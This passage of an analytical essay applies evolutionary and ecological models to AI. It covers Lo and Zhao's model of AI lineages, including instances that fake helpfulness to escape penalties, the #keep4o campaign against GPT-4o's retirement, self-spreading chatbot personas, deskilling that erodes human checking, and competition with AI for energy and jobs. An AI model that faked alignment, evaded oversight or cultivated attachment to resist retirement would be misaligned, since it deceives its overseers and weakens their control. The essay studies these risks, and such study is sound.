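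So a lineage can get most of its repairs from humans and still gain nothing by helping them. To benefit from helping, it needs a reward that its less helpful competitors don't get. Suppose one AI lineage keeps the electricity grid running, and people become richer and better at repairing computers as a result. If they then repair every lineage equally well, the helpful one has done the work for a benefit that its rivals share. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces replication by 5 percent per AI generation and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. Unless humans direct repairs toward helpful lineages, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in that time ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$). The cheating rhizobia pose the same problem, since a plant that grows well on one strain's nitrogen feeds the others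 too.

Humans can also reward helpful instances in normal times, with money, data or computing power. Let $B$ be this reward as a fraction of an instance's normal replication. If $rB$ is at least $c$, helping does not reduce an instance's replication overall, and natural selection favours full alignment. This is the most hopeful result in the paper. With the values in the table, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. The condition resembles the rule for kin selection, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness.

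### How the incentive can disappear

Over time, AI lineages may need less human help. If they can put resources into their own repair systems, natural selection favours whichever form of protection uses fewer resources. In the model, once self-repair uses fewer, the aligned share favoured by selection drops abruptly to zero, even though nothing about the humans has changed.

Growth alone can have the same effect. If a fixed number of human engineers has to look after more and more AI instances, each instance gets less help. Suppose a lineage's own restoration capacity starts at 1 percent of what humans offer each instance. With the values in the table, alignment disappears when the AI population has grown a little more than sixfold. This applies to repair work that has to be divided among instances, such as replacing damaged hardware, but not to a software patch, which takes the same work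 however many copies it fixes.

Humans may also stop targeting their help. Checking which AI systems deserve it takes time and money, but everyone benefits when AI behaves better, including people who never check. If each person decides alone, many will leave the checking to others. In the example, people who check properly restore the right instances 90 percent of the time, and people who don't check do no better than chance. About 89 percent of people would then have to check before natural selection favoured any alignment. Above that level, checking can sustain itself, but only if those who check keep enough of the benefit. A buyer who tests several assistants before choosing one keeps some of it.

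Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two inherited types, with the careless slowly outbreeding the careful. Taken literally, this is implausible, because skipping an evaluation report doesn't lead people to have more children. But firms and governments can also cut back on checking to avoid the cost, and they can do it much faster than populations evolve. They can also coordinate in ways that unconnected individuals can't, for example by funding an inspectorate through taxes so that everyone shares the cost.

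Punishing bad systems more harshly can favor those that fake helpfulness. In another version of the model, humans restrict the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed, and misjudge 10 percent of cases. Real helpfulness reduces an instance's replication by 10 percent, and a convincing imitation reduces it by 15 percent. Honest helpfulness spreads best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a penalized instance's copies. Openly self-directed instances spread best if the penalty is smaller, and convincing imitators spread best if it is larger, because they avoid the mistaken penalties that some honest instances receive.

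### How much alignment humans would need

Natural selection might favour some alignment but too little for humans. Lo and Zhao assume that each aligned action helps the human population grow and each self-directed action harms it, and that these effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If they increase without limit, humans need an aligned share above

$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

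where $\beta_+$ is the good that aligned activity does and $\beta_-$ is the harm that self-directed activity does. If helpful actions do twice as much good as self-directed ones do harm, the required share is one third, which is more than the 0.2 that perfect targeting produces in the example. At 0.2, helpful actions would have to do four times as much good as self-directed actions do harm. At 0.08, they would have to do about twelve times as much.

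When the share is too low, the outcome depends on whether AI can manage without humans. If it can grow faster than humans without their help, the human population in the model eventually falls to zero. If it can't restore itself at all, it can't wipe humans out, because as humans decline, they repair less, each failure does AI more damage, and the pressure on humans eases. Complete dependence gives humans some protection even from AI that does little to help them, though they may suffer badly before the pressure eases.

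In between, luck can decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, people become better able to restore AI as their numbers grow, which makes alignment more worthwhile, but AI is growing too. All 1,000 runs started from the same point and differed only in when failures occurred. Alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 percent of them. More failures early on helped humans by slowing AI while the human population was still growing.

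To see how sensitive the result is to the values used, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from illustrative ranges, assuming no self-restoration. The favoured share exceeded the required share in 2.4 percent of the draws. Adding a reward of 20 percent in normal times raised this to 36.4 percent. These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the underlying quantities. Lo and Zhao say the failure rate is especially uncertain.

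### Assumptions that carry the result

The insurance argument works only if a failure destroys a system for good unless someone restores it. But a company that loses a data centre usually still has a backup of the model's weights. Models most often stop running because their owners decide to replace them, and owners rarely ask which individual copies were helpful before deciding. The mechanism would be more relevant to agents that own their resources and run on their own servers.

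Another assumption is that instances of a lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Instances with the same weights may well act alike, especially if they coordinate. Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case in which all instances of a lineage do the same thing in a given generation. The lineage then can't spread its risk, and natural selection favours either full alignment or none. With $p = 0.02$ and $c = 0.1$, it favours no alignment unless humans target with more than about 99.4 percent accuracy. The aligned share of 0.08 therefore depends on variety within the lineage.

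The model may also be too pessimistic about the present, because most AI systems get copied because they help people. A chatbot that refused to help anyone would soon have no customers. In the model's terms, the reward for helping a paying user probably already exceeds the cost. The calculation is more useful for help that nobody pays for, such as protecting a stranger's privacy.

Finally, the humans in the model restore what is good for them, apart from some errors, which a lineage can influence only in the version with fakes. Real people may instead restore what they like, and an AI system can affect what they like.

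### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work. One creative business owner had used it as a partner and called its sudden loss a huge blow. In many posts, users also objected to having no choice, which Lai thinks helped turn private grief into a protest about users' rights. Similar feelings appeared in other languages.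 In a Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one user calls the old model a friend of the heart and says they cried all morning.

The sample is weak evidence about ordinary users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which chose to use the campaign's hashtag, and people may exaggerate in public. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses a much larger set of 61,846 posts collected over eight months, but these also came from the hashtag. It is better evidence of why supporters wanted the model than of how many people did. Their reasons included their relationship with it, doubts about whether the new model was an adequate replacement, and complaints about how OpenAI made its decisions.

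In Lo and Zhao's terms, the important question is whether people restored GPT-4o because it was good for them. For some it probably was. But OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, so the quality that brought the old model back may also have harmed some of its users. Users' accounts of what they lost may be unreliable, too. They called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison, tested the claim that empathy had declined and found that it had not. The paper also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

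None of this required intent on GPT-4o's part. If users campaign to keep models they are attached to, those models will tend to run for longer, just as floppy-eared spaniels leave more puppies when breeders prefer them. The effect here was modest, because the campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months and OpenAI decided each time whether to keep it.

### Personas that ask for copies

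A month after the protests began, Lopez (2025) published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which describes GPT-4o characters, or personas, that seemed to emerge in long conversations and then got their users to spread them. Many of these personas wrote obsessively about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and saved "spores", files from which a particular persona could be revived. Some moved their persona to another company's model, often at the persona's suggestion.

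This would be horizontal transmission, the route that favoured harsher viruses in the 1991 experiment. A persona that persuades its user to post seeds all day may spread well even if the user loses sleep, friends or a job. Lopez thinks most of the cases were parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but says that many were fairly benign and that one may have prevented a suicide. She thinks the pattern most likely arose without any human or machine planning it. *Persona Parasitology* examines what the parasite comparison would predict if taken seriously, and warns that there are important differences.

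The evidence is weak in several ways. Lopez searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, so she can show that such cases exist but not how common they are. She found few full transcripts and usually had to infer what happened from posts that the chatbot had mostly written. She judged for herself which users had been harmed, and published little about their beliefs, partly to protect them from hostile attention. The heaviest drug users and people with mental illness seemed especially likely to be involved, but without a comparison group she couldn't tell how much the chatbot had added to problems they already had.

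Her account also leaves open whether the personas spread from person to person. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half produced the right sort of persona, which suggests that the text can transmit it. Nobody counted how many new cases each seed caused. If each case leads on average to 0.8 more, an outbreak that starts with one case ends after about five. If it leads to 1.2, the outbreak can keep growing. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, multiplied in the spring of 2025 soon after an update to it, and became less common after OpenAI withdrew it in August. That looks more like exposure to a common source than spread between people. A model that readily produced such personas could explain most of the cases, with seeds adding some.

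One reader objected that you could describe Christianity in the same way, as a text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings to recite it in. This leaves out that Christians believe the text is true. Similarly, people who think a chatbot is conscious and needs their help may post its messages out of kindness. Lopez replied that an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy, and that this wouldn't make the fungus less of a parasite. Good intentions don't rule out parasitism, as she says, but the reader is right that beliefs explain why people pass something on. If people spread the messages mainly because of false beliefs about chatbots, correcting those beliefs might stop the spread without any change to the model.

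### Losing the ability to check

The nitrate experiment suggests that a host can be strict with its partner when it has an alternative. For people, the alternative to AI is often their own skill, and a few recent studies have tested whether using AI erodes that skill.

The most striking study concerns doctors who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot these growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the change, but in only 22.4 percent of patients examined without AI afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after the change. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random,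 so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

Two randomised experiments studied people who were still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than other students on maths practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without.

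The experiments show that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, and the Polish study suggests that people can also lose a skill they already have. None of the three studies followed people long enough to show whether the loss lasts, or tested whether they got worse at judging AI's work, which is the skill that targeting requires. But someone who can't write a program will probably find it harder to spot a fault in one. Even a small decline could matter. In Lo and Zhao's formula, with the values used above, a fall in targeting accuracy from 90 to 85 percent reduces the favoured aligned share from 0.08 to zero.

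Lo and Zhao also calculate how much human independence from AI natural selection would preserve. In their model, independent people have fewer children than others in normal times, but only they have children after a disastrous AI failure. Selection favours an independent share of $p_H/c_H$, up to a maximum of 1, where $p_H$ is the chance of such a failure in a human generation and $c_H$ is the fraction by which independence reduces normal reproduction. If independence reduces reproduction by 30 percent, a third of people stay independent when the chance of failure is 10 percent, but only a tenth do when AI is more reliable and the chance is 3 percent. Airlines deal with a similar problem by making pilots practise in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never meet. This training costs money every year, and it is easy to mistake for waste after a long run without accidents.

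## Do humans and AI need the same resources?

An AI system that no longer needed human help would have less reason to treat people well, but it might still do them little harm if it used nothing they needed. Whether AI could displace people the way invasive species displace native ones therefore depends partly on how much their needs overlap.

### How much overlap two populations can stand

In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in tubes with a fixed ration of food. Two species that ate the same bacteria each did well alone, but when he grew them together, one eliminated the other. When he paired the loser with a third species, which fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube, both survived. The general rule, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, is that two species limited by the same resource can't coexist indefinitely,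 because even a slight advantage eventually lets one take over. The winner is usually the species that can keep its numbers steady on the least food, since it eats the supply down to a level at which the other starves.

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations cover partial overlap as well:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1 + \alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\left(1 - \frac{N_2 + \alpha_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right)$$

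$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the two populations, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their growth rates when there is plenty of room. The carrying capacities, $K_1$ and $K_2$, are how many members of each population the environment would support without the other. The coefficient $\alpha_{12}$ is how much of population 1's resources one member of population 2 uses, as a fraction of what one member of population 1 uses, and $\alpha_{21}$ is the reverse.

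Suppose the carrying capacities are 100 and 1,000, and each member of the smaller population uses one full share of the larger population's resources, so $\alpha_{21} = 1$. If $\alpha_{12}$ is 0.05, both populations stop changing when $N_1 + 0.05N_2 = 100$ and $N_1 + N_2 = 1{,}000$, which gives about 53 and 947. If $\alpha_{12}$ is 0.2, a full population of 1,000 uses 200 of the smaller population's shares, but only 100 exist, so the smaller population disappears.

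| $\alpha_{12}$ | $K_2$ | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 53 | 947 |
| 0.09 | 1,000 | 11 | 989 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,500 | 26 | 1,474 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

In this example the smaller population survives only if $\alpha_{12}K_2$ is less than $K_1$. The growth rates affect how long this takes but not the outcome. The last two rows show that the smaller population can also disappear when each competitor uses no more than before, because the environment comes to support more competitors. Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily help. If each competitor needs half as much and twice as many can live as a result, the smaller population is hardly better off.

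### People and servers in the equations

*Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) notes that models of this kind have uses outside biology, such as modeling technology substitution and business competition, so they can in principle describe people and machines. $N_1$ would be the number of people, and $K_1$ the number the earth could feed and house without AI. $N_2$ would be the amount of AI, perhaps measured in servers, and $K_2$ the number of servers that could run with no people around. $\alpha_{12}$ would be the land, energy and water one server uses, as a fraction of what one person uses.

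Nobody could fill in these numbers today, and some of them would make no sense. If everyone vanished tomorrow, the power stations would soon stop and the servers with them, so $K_2$ is close to zero. An extra engineer increases the number of servers, which makes $\alpha_{21}$ negative, but competition requires it to be positive. The human population also isn't limited by a fixed carrying capacity. Birth rates have fallen furthest in rich countries, where food is plentiful, and people raise their own carrying capacity by building power stations and improving crops. So 53 and 947 are not forecasts, but the condition for survival is useful because it separates how much each machine takes from how many machines there are.

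Müller and colleagues warn that self-replicating AI will divert resources people need "sooner or later", as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts it. Their warning is mainly about the number of AI systems. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists energy, computing power and data as the shared resources. Energy is the one to worry about, because people can still use a book after a model has learned from it, and they lived without computers for most of their history.

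Boudry complains that such stories give AI the drives of an evolved creature. This is a fair criticism of some of them, but competitive exclusion doesn't require drives. Yeast in grape juice uses up the sugar without wanting to deprive other organisms of it. However, the warning does depend on AI escaping the kind of control that breeders have, as Müller and colleagues accept.

### Sherwin's separate worlds

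William Sherwin (2024) is much more optimistic in *Pan-Evo*. Lineages in nature often evolve to occupy different environments, and he thinks an AI that pursued its own interests intelligently might mostly settle elsewhere instead of fighting over Earth. He points out that people need plenty of water and oxygen, and carbon dioxide for their food plants, and that all three damage machines. Manufacturers can also build machines that tolerate far more heat, cold and radiation than people can. Much of Earth therefore suits people, while the places that suit machines best are rare here and common on the Moon and Mars.

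Sherwin calls such a split "panspeciation". Biologists often define a species as a group whose members can breed only with each other. Sherwin extends this to anything that carries information. Members of a panspecies affect each other mainly by exchanging information, and affect outsiders mainly through competition, cooperation or predation. By that definition, humans and language models have hardly begun to separate, since the models are trained on human writing and people read what they produce. Sherwin expects the split to begin as machines take over their own design and production.

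The idea has practical problems. Space is cold, but a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. A 100-megawatt data centre with radiator panels at about room temperature would need roughly 110,000 square metres of them, or about fifteen football pitches, even if both faces radiated. The machines would also need chips and spare parts, which for a long time would have to come from factories on earth. Sherwin's argument may apply more to where machines would end up than to the decades before that.

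A deeper problem is that being able to live somewhere harsh doesn't keep an organism out of milder places. In a 1961 study, the ecologist Joseph Connell compared two barnacle species on a Scottish shore. One lived high up, where it spent long hours out of the water, and the other lived lower down. When Connell removed the lower species, the upper one survived well in its place. It had lived only on the upper rocks because the other species smothered or crushed it further down. If people are like the lower species, they can keep the milder places only by outcompeting AI there.

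The coefficients also put specialists at a disadvantage. According to *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics*, if a specialist population lives on only some of the resources a generalist can use, the generalist harms the specialists at least as much as they harm each other, and they do less harm in return. For land, at least, people are the specialists, because wheat doesn't grow in deserts, while solar panels work both there and on wheat fields.

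Sherwin would presumably answer that an intelligent AI would see the benefit of dividing up the environment. His conclusion depends on AI "actually" becoming intelligent, and he calls the alternative artificial simulated stupidity. But a population under selection doesn't choose where to go. If some AI lineages left for Mars and others stayed because copying was easier here, humans would still share Earth with the ones that stayed.

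### What AI uses now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.5 percent of the 32,402 terawatt-hours the world generated that year, a total reported in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). The share covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments.

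The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, forecasts that data centres' electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* estimates that AI data centres will add 350 terawatt-hours of demand a year, more than Great Britain's total electricity use. Even so, all data centres together would use only about 3 percent of the world's electricity.

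Three percent is a small share, but Müller and colleagues' "sooner or later" would come about through steady doubling. If the share kept doubling every five years after 2030, data centres would use 96 percent of the world's electricity by 2055. Something, such as price or a lack of customers, would almost certainly stop this first. Greater efficiency hasn't stopped the growth so far. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but people have taken up new uses, such as video generation and agents, that can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

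Land is further from being a constraint. A solar farm in a sunny place yields roughly 0.1 terawatt-hours per square kilometre a year, so supplying all 1,000 terawatt-hours would take about 10,000 square kilometres. That is about the size of Lebanon, and equal to less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. Covering a tenth of the cropland with panels would produce nearly five times as much electricity as the world now generates. AI would have to grow larger than anyone is planning before it could starve people by taking their fields.

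Data centres also use modest amounts of water in total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that the power stations supplying them consumed about twelve times as much. American farmers take that combined amount for irrigation in about two days.

But people rely on local water and power, so competition can be serious in one town even when the world average is tiny. The Dalles, a town of about 16,000 people in Oregon, has hosted Google data centres since 2006. When the newspaper The Oregonian asked how much water they used, the city said the figure was a trade secret. It sued in 2021 to avoid releasing it, but gave up after 13 months. The records showed that Google's use had nearly tripled in five years, to more than a quarter of all the water used in the city. These were mostly ordinary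 data centres built before the current AI boom. There were people on both sides of the dispute, and the elected city government, which had its own reasons for wanting the data centres, including money, sided with Google.

Electricity grids have similar local limits. Asianet Newsable reports that the data centres planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can currently supply at peak, though the IEA doesn't expect all of them to be built. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* says the agency hasn't found a consistent link between data centres and higher electricity prices. A large new customer can help pay for a grid that has spare capacity, but households may pay more if utilities have to build new lines and power stations and spread the cost over everyone.

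Chips are scarcer than any of these. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, to last until at least the end of 2027. The shortage also affects people buying phones and laptops, because the same manufacturers make the memory for those devices, but people don't need them to survive. For now, AI companies mostly compete with each other for chips, the resource that limits them most. That is encouraging, because in ecology two populations tend to coexist when each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. The competition would no longer be mostly among AI companies if chips became plentiful and energy became the bottleneck.

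### The horses' wages

Economists usually discuss competition with machines in terms of jobs, and their standard warning is what happened to horses. Railways at first created work for horses, because goods had to be carted to and from the stations. The economic historian Gregory Clark puts the peak in England at 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the steam engine arrived. The internal combustion engine then replaced many of them, and by 1924 fewer than two million were left. The American population of horses and mules later fell by almost nine tenths. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

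Around 1915, about a quarter of American cropland grew food for horses and mules. Tractors didn't need this food, but as they spread, farmers turned the land over to other crops because those now earned more. A machine can therefore cause an animal to lose its food supply without competing for that food.

The usual reply to this warning is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system with a robot can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, and a person can write one report or clean one room. To clean a room, the AI system gives up 10 reports, while the person gives up only one. If the person cleans and the owner of the AI system gives them 5 reports per room, the person ends up with 5 reports an hour instead of 1, and the owner gives up 5 reports for a clean room instead of 10. This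 works however much better the AI system becomes, as long as it isn't better by the same factor at everything.

Ricardo's argument shows that the person has something to sell, but it does little to establish the price. If an hour of the AI system's time costs 50 dollars and it can clean a room for 5 dollars, nobody will pay more than 5 dollars to a person who takes an hour to clean the same room. If the system's cost falls to 5 dollars an hour, the most the person can earn is 50 cents an hour. The person is still better off trading than working alone, but may not earn enough to live on. Working alone also requires a place to work, just as a horse would have needed its own field to live by grazing.

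The blogger Noah Smith argued in 2024 that wages may stay high because AI systems' time will stay expensive. If the supply of chips is limited and each chip can earn far more doing research than cleaning, their owners won't use them for cleaning. This is a good argument as long as people don't need the scarce input themselves. Smith acknowledged that if energy is what limits AI, people will have to pay more for energy as AI becomes able to earn more from each unit of it. He suggested that governments could limit how much energy AI is allowed to use.

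An invented example shows how lopsided the bidding for electricity could be. A server that draws one kilowatt and rents for 2 dollars an hour could stay profitable if electricity rose from 10 cents to a dollar per kilowatt-hour, as long as its other costs were low enough. The same increase would raise the yearly bill of a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours from 1,000 to 10,000 dollars. A market favors the buyer who can still afford the highest price, unlike the competition in Gause's tubes, which was won by the species that could survive on the least food.

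Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI could push human wages below subsistence by adding workers much faster than anyone can add land, factories and machines. How far wages fall depends on how much production needs inputs that nobody can make more of. In a simple model where AI workers can replace human ones perfectly and a fraction $s$ of all income goes to inputs that don't grow, multiplying the workforce by $L$ multiplies wages by $L^{-s}$. With a hundred times as many workers and $s = 0.35$, wages fall to 20 percent of their old level. But this assumes that factories and machines are fixed, and AI workers could build more of them. If only land and similar inputs are fixed and $s$ is 0.05, wages fall to 79 percent, and a modest improvement in technology would more than make up the difference.

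### Owners and voters

Unlike horses, people own the land, the power stations and the AI companies. If wages collapsed while the economy grew, some owners would become very rich. Property would protect those who have it, but the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 percent of its wealth. Most people would have to rely on votes and the power to make rules, which horses also lacked. They could tax the owners and pay everyone an income, as Moravec proposed, or reserve farmland and electricity for human use.

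*Serious Games*, a 2026 paper on how humans and AI may evolve together, suggests modelling their conflicts over resources as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer mounting losses until one withdraws. How long each side persists depends on how much it values the resource and how much loss it can tolerate. The paper suggests that repeated contests might lead to conventions or agreements. Property is partly a convention of this kind, about who gives way. Such conventions seem reasonable to expect between sides that can hurt each other, but they seem harder to count on if the losses from a long dispute fall almost entirely on people.

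Humans could also keep every legal right and still, without any theft, control a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose people control 99 percent of it directly, and AI systems manage the other 1 percent with no effective human oversight. If the human-controlled part grows by 2 percent a year and the AI-managed part by 10 percent, with all profits reinvested, the AI-managed part becomes the larger one after 61 years. This outcome requires people to leave the systems unsupervised and their profits untouched for two generations. A tax or shareholder intervention could change it at any point.

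It is harder to say whether people would use those powers in time. *Instrumental succession* predicts that competition will push AI systems and the people who control them to acquire ever more resources, and it recommends merging with AI rather than competing with it. A merged human would presumably still need food. Governments have long needed their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gives citizens some leverage. Many political scientists think that states funded by oil are less accountable to their citizens because they need less from them, and the same might happen in a state funded by taxes on data centres. The evidence on oil is mixed, though. Norway already had strong elections, courts and tax offices when it made its first big oil find in 1969, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund that parliament oversees.
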